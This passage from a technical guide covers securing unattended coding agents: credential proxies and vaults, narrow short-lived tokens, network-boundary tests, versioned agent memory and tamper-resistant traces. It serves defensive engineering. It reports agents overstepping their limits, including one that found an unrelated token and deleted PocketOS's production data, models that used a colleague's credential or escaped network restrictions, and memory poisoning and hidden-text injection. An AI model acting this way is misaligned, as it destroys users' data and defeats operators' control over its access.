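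On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. The damage was small because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release didn't start it. It isn't clear who stole the token, or whether they used the weakness that Khan had found.

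Cline revoked the token, released a clean version and added support for publishing with a short-lived identity that GitHub issues for each release. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a security company, advises maintainers to also disable publishing with the older kind of token. Otherwise a thief can still publish with an old token that the project no longer needs.

An agent that reads text written by strangers should have no access to release credentials. The upgrade jobs also read such text, in the payment library's release notes and in the packages themselves.

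### Using a credential without seeing it

An agent needs to perform actions that require a credential, such as pushing code, but it doesn't need the credential itself. Anthropic's Managed Agents service has two ways to let an agent perform these actions without giving it the credential.

When the service sets up the sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to clone the code and configures Git's connection to the server with the same token. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token. An operator who copies this design has to be careful about where the token is stored. Git normally saves the server's address in the repository's configuration file, and if the token is part of that address, any code in the sandbox can read it.

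Claude Code on the web avoids this problem with a Git proxy. Git inside the sandbox has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the request's contents, including whether the push goes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. This check can restrict a job to its own branch more reliably than prefix rules.

For other services, Managed Agents keeps the credentials in a vault, a protected store outside the sandbox. In the library upgrade, a staging deployment could work the same way:

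1. The agent calls the deployment tool.
2. The call reaches a proxy with a session token that identifies the job.
3. The proxy checks that this job may deploy this service, and fetches the real credential from the vault.
4. The proxy calls the deployment service and returns only the result.

Anthropic's harness never receives the credentials either, so an error message or a log entry from the harness can't reveal them.

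Docker's proxy similarly adds the model provider's key to requests after they leave the sandbox. But by default, Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs login requests with them. The keys stay on the host, yet any process in the sandbox can request a signature and log in wherever those keys work. The operator should turn this forwarding off for unattended jobs.

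### Why hidden tokens should also be narrow and short-lived

Giving tokens narrow scopes limits the damage from a theft, but Anthropic argues that this isn't enough. Choosing a scope means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and that guess gets less safe as models improve. There is some evidence for this concern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found leftover signing material and used it to create a new administrator credential.

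A malicious package can't copy a hidden token, but it can still use it by sending requests through the same proxy as the agent, and the proxy may not be able to tell the package's requests from the agent's. If the token covers all 40 repositories and the proxy doesn't check the destination, the package can change all 40.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes an npm package that offered a web interface for Codex and worked as advertised for about a month before an update began stealing login tokens. One of the tokens never expired, so a thief could use the victim's account indefinitely. In Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*, the security company CloudSEK says a bad package can disappear within minutes, while the credentials it copied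 may work for weeks or months.

Expiry doesn't stop an attacker who acts immediately. The malware in Nx Console could have used stolen short-lived tokens to publish packages with valid signatures. The three protections therefore work best together:

| The job's token | What a malicious package could do |
|---|---|
| Broad, long-lived and readable | Copy it and change all 40 repositories until somebody revokes it |
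| Broad and long-lived, but hidden | Change all 40 repositories through the proxy while the job runs |
| Narrow and short-lived, but readable | Copy it and change one repository until it expires |
| Narrow, short-lived and hidden | Change one repository through the proxy while the job runs |

### Tokens for one library upgrade

For one of the 40 jobs, the credentials could look like this:

| Purpose | What the job may do | What it may not do |
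|---|---|---|
| Code | Read one repository, push to the job's own branch and open one pull request | Merge, or reach another repository |
| Packages | Read from the company's mirror | Publish |
| Ticket | Comment on the job's own ticket | Close it or read unrelated tickets |
| Deployment | Deploy this service to staging | Touch production or delete anything |
| Email | Save one draft to the service's owner | Send it |
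| Model | Use the model up to the job's spending limit | Create further keys |

Many services can't issue tokens this narrow. The company should then choose the narrowest scope available and have the proxy check the rest, such as the branch name or the number of pull requests.

If each attempt is limited to two hours (an illustrative figure), its tokens could expire ten minutes after the limit. The worker should request them when it takes the job. If the company issued all the tokens when it queued the jobs, some would have to last eight hours, because only ten agents run at a time and the last jobs might not start until hour six.

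The tokens should last at least until the job's time limit. If one expires sooner, a push can fail for lack of permission, and the models in Lim and Neo's study sometimes responded to that kind of failure by using a colleague's credential.

Each retry should get new tokens, and the proxy should stop accepting the old ones. If the first worker's machine had only frozen and later resumes, the proxy will refuse its requests. This provides fencing even for services that can't check attempt numbers, although a request the proxy has already forwarded may still arrive late. The idempotency keys have to stay the same across attempts, so the company should check that its deployment service recognises an old key sent with a new token.

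These limits apply only inside the sandbox. Once a job deploys to staging, the agent's code and the new packages run there with staging's credentials and network access. If staging holds a copy of the production database password, a malicious package can steal it. A package can also steal release tokens from the servers that test pushed branches, if those servers hold them. The company should keep production secrets out of staging and the test servers, and restrict their network access too.

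### The PocketOS deletion

The loss of PocketOS's production data involved one token with broad permissions, stored in a file the agent could read. Most of the story comes from founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether his hosting provider, Railway, could recover the data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

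According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging and decided to delete a storage volume because a credential didn't match. To do this, it found a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. Crane says he didn't know the token could also delete volumes.

The agent sent Railway one request with that token, and Railway immediately deleted a production volume. Crane says Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. The next morning, some of the car rental businesses had no record of customers who arrived to pick up vehicles. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

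On 27 April, Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

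Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the single request took effect at once. We have only Crane's account of the task and of how the agent came to look for a token. Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all, but Abdelwahab says they could be limited to one project and even one environment. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make this clear. Such limits control where a token works, but a token that can manage domains there may also be able to delete volumes. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, one limited to production might still have allowed the deletion.

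| Step | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | A fresh sandbox with only the repository, and credentials in a vault |
| It contacts Railway's API | An egress policy without Railway, or a proxy that forwards only deployments |
| The token works on production | A token limited to staging |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | A waiting period during which someone can undo the deletion |
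| The backups disappear with the volume | Copies in a separate place, under separate credentials |

The project's written rules had already failed to stop the agent. A list of allowed domains might not have helped either, because the agent may have needed Railway for its work in staging. The vault and the staging token would have been more reliable, because neither depends on the agent's judgment.

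Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a volume deletion within 48 hours, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Railway's documentation says that the command for deleting files on a volume in its command-line tool also won't run when an AI agent calls it. This block wouldn't have prevented the April deletion, because the agent sent its request straight to the API.

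### Testing the network boundary

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to be offline but had live internet access. Anthropic says checking all access paths beforehand could have prevented the incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an agent limited to a stored copy of the web had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers.

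The worker's checks before each job therefore have to cover the network too, and one test isn't enough. In OpenAI's case the web proxy did block the agent's direct request, so a test that only tried to open a web page would have passed. The worker should try each route from inside the sandbox:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Download a package from the mirror | Succeeds |
| Contact an unlisted domain through the proxy | The proxy refuses |
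| Contact an outside server without the proxy | No connection |
| Look up an unlisted domain through DNS | No answer |
| Contact another job's sandbox | No connection |
| Push a test commit to another job's branch | The Git proxy refuses |
| Request the status of a production deployment | The proxy refuses |
| Search files and environment variables for the job's real tokens | Finds none |

The tests use requests that would do little harm if the boundary failed. For example, the production test requests only a status, because an attempted deployment might go through.

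Tests cover only the routes that somebody thought of, which is a good reason to have a second layer, such as a firewall on the host that blocks everything except the proxy. The company should test each layer with the other switched off, in a sandbox that contains no agent and no secrets. If both are on, the firewall can hide a hole in the proxy's rules until the firewall fails too.

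## Keeping the agent's memory under version control

A fresh sandbox for every job protects the other jobs, but destroying it erases what the agent learned. If the agent upgrading the billing service spends half an hour finding out that the service's tests need a running database, the next agent has to find that out again unless the first one left a note outside the sandbox. Such notes save work, but they can carry mistakes from one job to the next. Neither the sandbox nor the network rules stop these mistakes, because the operator wants the notes to get through.

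### What an agent needs to remember

A model starts every session with an empty context window, so it must be given any information it needs about earlier work. Loading the full record would be a poor idea even if it fit. Anthropic argues that models have a limited attention budget and advises developers to give them the smallest set of useful text. An agent that keeps notes on disk can read just what the current step needs.

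People use the word "memory" for several kinds of record:

| Record | Who writes it | Example from the library upgrade | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | People | The command that runs the tests | Until somebody changes it |
| Task list | The operator or a planning agent | "Replace the old refund call: not done" | Until the job ends |
| Progress notes | The agent | "Refund tests pass, two invoice tests still fail" | Until the job ends |
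| Lessons | The agent, for later jobs | "The tests need a running database" | Across jobs |
| Session log | The harness | Every reply, tool call and result | As long as the company keeps its records |

The harness loads instruction files, usually with names such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each session. The agent should be able to read them but not change them, just as it can't change its own settings. It shouldn't be able to change the session log either. Lessons need the most care, because one agent writes them and others act on them without having seen the evidence.

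### Anthropic's progress-file harness

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a harness from November 2025 for projects too long for one context window. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on that post, lists the two failures the harness was meant to prevent. The agent either tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, or found a partly finished project and declared it done.

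The harness divides the work like this:

1. In the first session, an initializer agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also writes a start-up script and a progress file, and sets up a Git repository.
2. Each later session begins with an empty context. The coding agent reads the progress file and the Git history, then picks one unfinished feature.
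3. It starts the application and checks that the existing features still work.
4. It builds the feature, tests it and sets the feature's `passes` field to true.
5. It commits the code and updates the progress file for the next session.

The agent may change only the `passes` field in the feature list. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the team stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

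This rule was an instruction to the model, but an operator can enforce it by having the harness compare the new list with the last committed version and reject any change the rule doesn't allow. Even then, the `passes` field records only the agent's opinion of its own work. In a later harness, Anthropic used three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator.

Some parts of a memory system become unnecessary as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context was running out, so Anthropic made the harness clear the context and start afresh from notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so it no longer needed the resets. The 40 upgrades would still need notes with a better model, because each job starts with an empty context.

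### What Git does for a note

Suppose the company keeps its lessons as text files in a Git repository. Git's operations then apply to a note in the same way as to code:

- A commit saves a new version with an author, a time and a message. The harness should add the job's identifier, the attempt number and the model, because an agent could get these wrong.
- A diff shows exactly what changed between two versions, including a warning that an agent has deleted.
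- A branch gives one job its own copy of the notes, so other jobs don't see its changes.
- A merge brings the changes on a branch into the shared notes. If two branches changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict and somebody has to resolve it.
- A revert adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one. Both stay in the history.

These operations help the company find out where a false note came from and give it a chance to stop the note before other jobs read it, but none of them checks whether a note is true.

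### Four versioned memory systems

Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, keeps an agent's notes in a Git repository that it calls a context repository. The agent always sees the folder tree. Files in the `system/` folder load in full, and the agent opens the others when it needs them. A background process reviews recent conversations and saves what seems important. It works in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, so it doesn't interfere with the main agent.

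*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent four commands for managing its own notes. COMMIT summarizes recent steps, BRANCH opens a separate line of work for trying an alternative, MERGE combines two branches, and CONTEXT fetches older records in as much detail as the agent requests. All branches share a roadmap of the project, and each has its own summaries and a full log of its steps. COMMIT also saves the code, so the notes and code stay matched.

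Beads, an open-source task tracker for coding agents, stores tasks and the dependencies between them. An agent can list unblocked tasks and claim one. Beads keeps this data in Dolt, a SQL database with Git-style commits, branches and merges. Unlike Git, which compares lines of text, Dolt compares individual fields in a table.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes putting decisions into the commit messages of the code itself, as labelled lines that Git calls trailers. One of the upgrade commits might look like this:

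```
Pass refund amounts in cents

Constraint: The new library rejects decimal amounts
Rejected: Convert in the database | other services read it
Not-tested: Refunds in currencies without cents
Directive: Check the currency before changing the rounding
```

A later agent editing the refund code can look up these lines first and avoid trying the rejected idea again. The record stays attached to the change it explains because both belong to the same commit. But nobody can correct the record without rewriting the commit history, so a mistaken `Constraint` line stands until a later commit contradicts it.

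The four systems handle two agents writing at once in different ways:

| System | When two agents write at once | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Letta | Each works in its own worktree, and Git merges the results | The background process merges its notes automatically, without a human review |
| Git Context Controller | Each line of work has its own branch, and a merge produces a combined summary | All branches share one roadmap, and Wu and colleagues didn't test two agents writing at once |
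| Beads on Dolt | Identifiers based on hashes keep new tasks from clashing, and Dolt merges changes to different fields | Two fields can each be valid but make no sense together |
| Lore | Each agent writes its own commits on its own branch, so there are no notes to merge | Merging a branch as a single commit can discard the messages |

A merge without conflicts only means that the changes didn't touch the same lines or fields. One job might write in `billing.md` that the test database listens on port 5432, while another writes in `testing.md` that it listens on port 5433. Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the next agent reads two different port numbers. In a task database, one agent could close a task while another adds an unfinished task that blocks it.

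Keeping one file per topic helps, because two notes about the same topic are more likely to cause a merge conflict that a person can see. The company could also have a model search the merged notes for contradictions, although it will probably miss some. When a program can test a fact, such as a port number, running the test is a better check.

### Does memory improve the agent's work?

Wu and colleagues tested their controller on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 80.2% with the controller and 66.6% with SWE-agent, the harness the controller was built on. An agent that regularly compressed its history into summaries solved 74.0%. The controller also helped the other five models in the study.

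Tests with parts of the system removed show where the gain came from:

| Set-up with Claude 4 Sonnet | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No structured memory | 67.2% |
| Plus roadmap and commits | 69.1% |
| Plus detailed logs and retrieval | 75.3% |
| Plus data on the project's structure | 77.8% |
| Plus branches and merges | 80.2% |

Detailed logs and a way to search them added 6.2 points, more than any other step. Commits with the roadmap added 1.9 and branches with merges added 2.4, or roughly ten tasks each. A single result on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so these two gains could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence for keeping detailed records than for versioning them.

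The full system also made 111 tool calls per task, compared with 62 for SWE-agent, so part of the gain may come from extra work. The paper gives the context window as 32,768 tokens in the text but 327,000 in the results table. The difference matters because outside notes should help most when the window is small. The controller first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper still uses 2025 models. As with Anthropic's context resets, newer models may need this help less.

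Other tests found smaller benefits or none. *CommitDistill* (Chukkapalli, Avula et al., 2026) extracted 1,167 notes from 25,000 commits in five public projects. Two people checked 40 of the notes and found only about half useful. When the researchers supplied such notes for 200 past bug fixes, two AI judges detected no improvement over fixes made without them.

Old notes can make answers worse. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, tested this on 12 questions about a production software system. A model scored, from 0 to 1, whether the material supplied was enough to answer each question. A map of the current code scored 0.63 on average. Adding records of past sessions lowered the score to 0.29. A filter that let through only confident matches raised it to 0.50, mainly by blocking 11 of the 12 records.

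Guo makes Rekal, the memory tool in the test, and the test used only 12 questions and one judge, far too few for precise figures. But the result deserves some weight because it counts against the obvious way of using Guo's own product. Guo advises checking the code itself for how it works now, and using memory only for what happened earlier and why.

### Do instruction files help?

Instruction files have been tested more than lessons have. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agent and model combinations on two sets of Python tasks. The first set was 300 tasks from SWE-bench, for which the agents generated their own instruction files. The second was 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written such files.

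| File | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench tasks | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated, less-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers, less-known projects | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Some later papers, including *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), still cite the study as showing that instruction files generally reduce success. The revised version supports only the weaker claim that instruction files cost more and don't clearly help.

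The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which are common in such files, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Another experiment suggests the opposite effect on cost. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared runs of the same tasks with and without a file. According to gianfree's notes, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), the file cut running time by about 29% and output by about 17%. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a company has to run its own comparison to learn how a file would affect its bill.

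There is little evidence on what to put in the files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that common advice, such as keeping files under 300 lines, had never been tested in a controlled experiment. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites one experiment in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones, and another in which most of the benefit came from rules that name a concrete command or path.

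For the upgrades, the file should probably be short, with just the test command, any conventions the agent couldn't guess, and the limits on the job. The limits should be included to prevent overreach, even if they don't help the agent solve more tasks.

### Does versioning make memory safer?

The studies above measure how well agents finish tasks or answer questions, not whether version control limits the damage from a bad note. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tests whether an agent can return to an earlier snapshot of its memory, using a system that saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write.

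The agents first took in a long conversation, then received a request such as "undo the update about the move", and then had to answer questions as if nothing later had happened. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

| Method | Long conversations (LoCoMo) | Frequent updates (MemoryAgentBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later information | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Search the memory without restoring it | 28.9% | 35.5% |
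| Restore an earlier snapshot | 36.1% | 53.8% |

If an agent has recorded something false, the company should therefore remove the note instead of adding another that tells agents to ignore it. The models were small and the material was conversation, so a current coding agent might handle a correction better. Removing the note is still simple and doesn't depend on how well the model handles corrections.

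ChronoMem was much worse at working out which version the user meant. Its first choice was right 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo. On MemoryAgentBench, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's results table but 39.4% in its text. An operator should therefore choose the exact commit to undo rather than leave the choice to a search.

Restoring a whole snapshot also removes every good note that other jobs have added since it was taken. ChronoMem then discards the later versions, which an investigator might need. A Git revert can undo one commit and leave the rest. ChronoMem has no branches, and it lets only one process at a time change a user's memory. Su and colleagues didn't test it with many agents writing at once.

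None of these experiments tested whether version control reduces the damage from a false note planted among coding agents. The case for version control is based on what its operations do, which the library upgrade can illustrate.

### One false note and 33 later jobs

Suppose all 40 jobs share one folder of lessons, and each agent checks it just before running the tests. In job 7, the payment tests fail because their database didn't start. The agent finds an old comment in that service's code that marked the tests as optional, and adds a lesson: "The payment tests may be skipped for this upgrade." Jobs 1 to 6 have already run their tests, but the other 33 jobs read the lesson.

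In the morning, a reviewer notices that one upgrade has no payment test results. To find the others, the company can follow the note's provenance, the record of where it came from and who used it:

1. Search the history for the commit that added the sentence. Its details point to job 7, and that job's session log shows the database failure.
2. List the jobs that read a version of the notes containing that commit. This finds all 33, provided the harness recorded the version each time an agent read the notes.
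3. Check the logs to see which of these jobs skipped the tests. Suppose 21 did and 12 ran them anyway (illustrative figures). With job 7 itself, 22 upgrades lack payment tests.
4. Look for copies. If three of the later jobs wrote lessons of their own, such as "Skip payment tests, as in the other services", those notes survive when the company reverts job 7's commit.

Git records who wrote a note but not who read it, so without the version numbers in the session logs, the company would have to check all 40 upgrades.

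The company can now revert the four notes in seconds, which protects any job that starts afterwards but doesn't fix the 22 upgrades. Their pull requests look finished, and some of the upgrades may already be running in staging. Somebody has to block those pull requests, run the payment tests on each branch in a clean environment, and send the failures back for more work. A job still in progress may also have the false note in its context window, and the revert won't remove it from there.

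Reviewing lessons before they reached other jobs would have prevented most of this. Every job would start from the same approved, read-only version of the notes and write new lessons to its own branch. A person would read the diffs in the morning and merge the good ones. The false note would have affected one upgrade instead of 22.

The drawback is that holding lessons back also delays the good ones. If a useful note would save each of the 33 later jobs ten minutes, holding it back adds 330 minutes of agent time. With ten agents running at once, that makes the night about half an hour longer, which seems acceptable. If the company runs one job ahead of the other 39 anyway, it can review that job's lessons before the others start.

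Review also takes attention. At three lessons per job, the reviewer would face 120 every morning and would soon start approving them unread. It helps to limit each job to one or two lessons and to require a few details:

- What the agent saw that supports the lesson, with a link to the step in the session log.
- Which service it applies to. Job 7's note might have been harmless if it had covered only one.
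- A command that checks whether it still holds, if there is one.

The harness can reject some notes automatically. A note may add a fact about the tests, but it should never let an agent skip them, so a word like "skip" or "disable" near the name of a required check is a good reason to hold the note back. The release gates should also run the payment tests regardless of what the notes contain.

Guo's tool instead shares the record of a session only if the session's code has reached the main branch, so code review and automated tests act as the filter. This takes no extra reviewer time, but it doesn't check whether the note is accurate, so a correct upgrade can come with a false lesson. If job 7's change happened to work and the reviewer didn't notice that the tests were missing, its note would be shared too.

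### Planted notes, stale notes and secrets

Job 7's mistake was accidental, but an attacker can try to cause the same result by placing an instruction in the payment library's release notes and hoping that an agent saves it as a lesson. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. A planted instruction normally affects only the job that reads it, but one saved as a lesson carries over to later jobs, even if they never open the release notes. Su and colleagues cite AgentPoison, an earlier attack on agents' memories, as evidence that memory poisoning can create lasting hidden behaviour.

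Version control is of limited help here because the history would correctly name job 7 as the author, even though the words came from a stranger. The harness should also record which outside pages and packages the agent had read before it wrote the note. If the company later learns that the release notes were malicious, it can then find every lesson written by a job that had read them. An agent that handles text from the public, such as Cline's issue assistant, should have no write access to shared memory.

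A note can also start out true and become false. "Version 4.1 of the library rounds refunds incorrectly" is useful until version 4.2 fixes the bug. After that, the note may lead agents to keep a workaround that now causes errors. Git shows how old a note is but not whether it is still true. Stetsenko's proposed tool includes a command that lists constraints that may be out of date, and Guo's regenerates its map of the code from the current commit. For ordinary lessons, a simple substitute is an expiry date, after which the harness stops loading the note unless someone renews it.

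Git keeps deleted text in its history, which is a problem when a note contains a secret. If an agent writes the password of a test database into a lesson, a later commit can delete the line, but anyone with a copy of the repository can still read the old version. The company should first replace the password, because rewriting the history doesn't change copies that people have already made. Rewriting also changes the identifiers of later commits, so the session logs would refer to versions that no longer exist.

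It is better to catch secrets before the commit. Guo's tool removes secrets and hides file paths before it stores anything. Filters like this recognise known patterns, such as the standard form of an access key, but can miss a password in an ordinary sentence. Keeping real credentials out of the sandbox is more reliable.

### When plain files are enough

Many operators don't need a memory product. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a script and a JSON file are enough to build a working long-running agent in an evening. He sees most of what Google and Anthropic have added as making that pattern recoverable, secure and observable. For one agent on one project, committing a progress file along with the code already records who changed the file and what changed, and lets operators restore earlier versions.

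Plain files stop working when there are too many to read. Guo tested search methods on a documentation project with about 1,400 recorded sessions. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the right session first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. A plain word search scored 0.005 on the raw transcripts and 0.021 on cleaned-up ones. A search index that combined word matching with similarity of meaning scored 0.225, or about 0.31 after tuning. That is more than ten times the word search's best score, but the index still often fails to put the right session near the top.

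The company can keep the notes in Git and still search them with an index that it rebuilds from them whenever they change. Reverting a false note then removes it from the search results too. If the notes exist only in a search database, that database has to keep old versions and record who wrote them, and not every product does.

The upgrades might leave the company with a few dozen useful lessons. A small Git repository with one file per topic should be enough to store them, because an agent can find the lessons it needs by looking at file names. The repository should be separate from the 40 services' code, so that a job can propose a lesson without gaining access to another service. Beads or a similar tracker becomes more useful if agents start creating tasks for one another, because a text file works poorly when many agents claim tasks at the same time.

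## Recording and reviewing what the agent did

The harness had recorded which version of the notes each agent read, so the company could identify the 21 later upgrades that followed job 7's false note. The servers' logs would have shown that some jobs started the payment tests and others didn't, but not why.

### What an agent's record adds to a system log

Ordinary security logs record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection. OpenAI explains that if the process belongs to Codex, security staff still have to work out why it acted and what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export log events for user prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, use of outside tool servers, and connections the network proxy allowed or refused.

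For one of the upgrades, the two kinds of record might compare like this:

| Event | System log | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | A test program ran for six minutes | The model asked for the run after changing the refund code, and 212 tests passed |
| File change | `refunds.py` changed | Which edit changed it, and the task the agent was working on |
| Deployment | A program connected to a proxy | The reviewer approved the deployment, the proxy allowed the request and the service reported success |

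### One job as a trace

A trace records one run as linked steps, called spans. Each span includes its start and end times, inputs, result and identifier, along with the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it.

Here is part of an illustrative trace for job 12, which upgrades the invoicing service. The full trace would have hundreds of spans, but these six lead from the queue to staging:

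| Span | Parent | Time | What it records | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job | None | 01:30–02:58 | "Upgrade the payment library and deploy to staging once the tests pass" | Job 12, attempt 1 |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 02:40 | The model asks to run the tests, commit and push | Tool call A |
| 3. Command | 2 | 02:40–02:46 | 212 tests pass, and the Git proxy accepts the push | Tool call A, commit 4f9c2e1 |
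| 4. Model call | 1 | 02:47 | The model asks for a staging deployment | Tool call B, commit 4f9c2e1 |
| 5. Approval | 4 | 02:47 | The automatic reviewer approves | Tool call B |
| 6. Deployment | 4 | 02:47–02:49 | The proxy allows the request, and the service reports success | Tool call B, commit 4f9c2e1, key `job-12-deploy-4f9c2e1`, deployment 9031 |

Suppose a tester finds that staging rounds refunds wrongly. The deployment service lists deployment 9031 with its idempotency key, which contains the job number and the commit. The tester can trace the commit to span 3, then follow tool call A back to the model's reply in span 2. The session log shows all the input the model had when it wrote that reply.

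This works only if each system passes the identifiers on. The harness has to copy the tool call's identifier into the command's span, put the job number in the commit message and send the key with the deployment. Otherwise the company has to match events by timestamp, which is unreliable when ten agents are working at once. If the harness replays saved steps after a crash, it should mark them as replayed so that nobody counts the same deployment twice.

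The company can record all this in the common trace formats defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. The project's conventions for generative AI set the names of spans and their fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the model, for example `chat gpt-6-astra`. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, extends these rules to agents.

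The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), recent releases renamed the field for the model's provider (version 1.37), added conventions for tool servers (1.39), and required each tool span's name to include the tool's name (1.41). The project had also tried recording every chat message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. In June 2026 the conventions moved to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that as of 21 August they had no official release there and were still labelled "Development".

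For an operator, the main risk is that a search silently misses some traces. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tools use version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old field names by default and offer the newest ones as an option. Two tools in the same company may therefore store the provider's name in different fields, `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search on one field will miss traces that use the other. The company should choose one version, record it with each trace and rerun its saved searches after every update. It will probably also need its own fields for the job number, the attempt and the idempotency key.

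### Keeping the record where the agent can't change it

If the log were a file inside the sandbox, an agent cleaning up temporary files could delete it, and the worker would destroy it with the rest of the environment at the end of the job. A malicious package could remove just the lines that show what it did.

Anthropic's session log for Managed Agents avoids this because it sits outside the sandbox. The harness can read back any part of it, such as the few events before a particular action, and an investigator needs to be able to do the same.

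For the upgrades, the company could protect the log like this:

- The harness's credential for the log lets it add events but not change or delete them. The sandbox has no such credential and no network route to the log.
- Each event has a number and a hash of the event before it, so a missing or altered event breaks the chain. Every night the company copies the latest hash to another system, because an intruder who controlled the whole log could otherwise recalculate the chain.
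- If the harness can't reach the log, it doesn't carry out any outside effects.

A protected log can still contain false statements. If a package prints "212 tests passed" without running any tests, the harness will record that line. Planted text in a tool's output could also mislead a model that reviews the log. The harness should therefore mark which fields came from inside the sandbox, and the reviewer should treat those fields as unverified.

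### Recording by the harness and by the operating system

When an agent runs `python migrate.py`, the harness records the command and its output. If the script also starts six other programs, changes 30 files and contacts a server, the harness doesn't record those actions unless the script prints them.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records agents from the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that checks small programs and then runs them inside the kernel. Some of AgentSight's probes read the traffic between the agent and the model at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts it. Others record when a process starts, opens a file or makes a connection.

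AgentSight builds a tree of the agent's process and all its child processes, and ignores everything else on the machine. It then uses three clues to link an action to the model reply that caused it: the process's place in the tree, a delay of at most 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both. A second model checks the linked events for problems.

In one test, hidden text on a web page led an agent that was building a project to send out a system file. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model noticed that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. The record contained the evidence, but one test doesn't show how often a model would spot it.

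Tracking processes by their family tree can also miss some of what the agent caused. If an agent writes a script and the machine's scheduler runs it an hour later, the script's process doesn't descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model a label that the kernel passes on. A child process inherits the label, a file gets it when a labelled process writes to it, and any process that later opens the file gets it too. A reviewer can therefore trace the delayed script to the exchange that produced it.

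Both groups measured how much longer Claude Code took with recording switched on, and Bao and colleagues also tested AgentSight again on their own machine:

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

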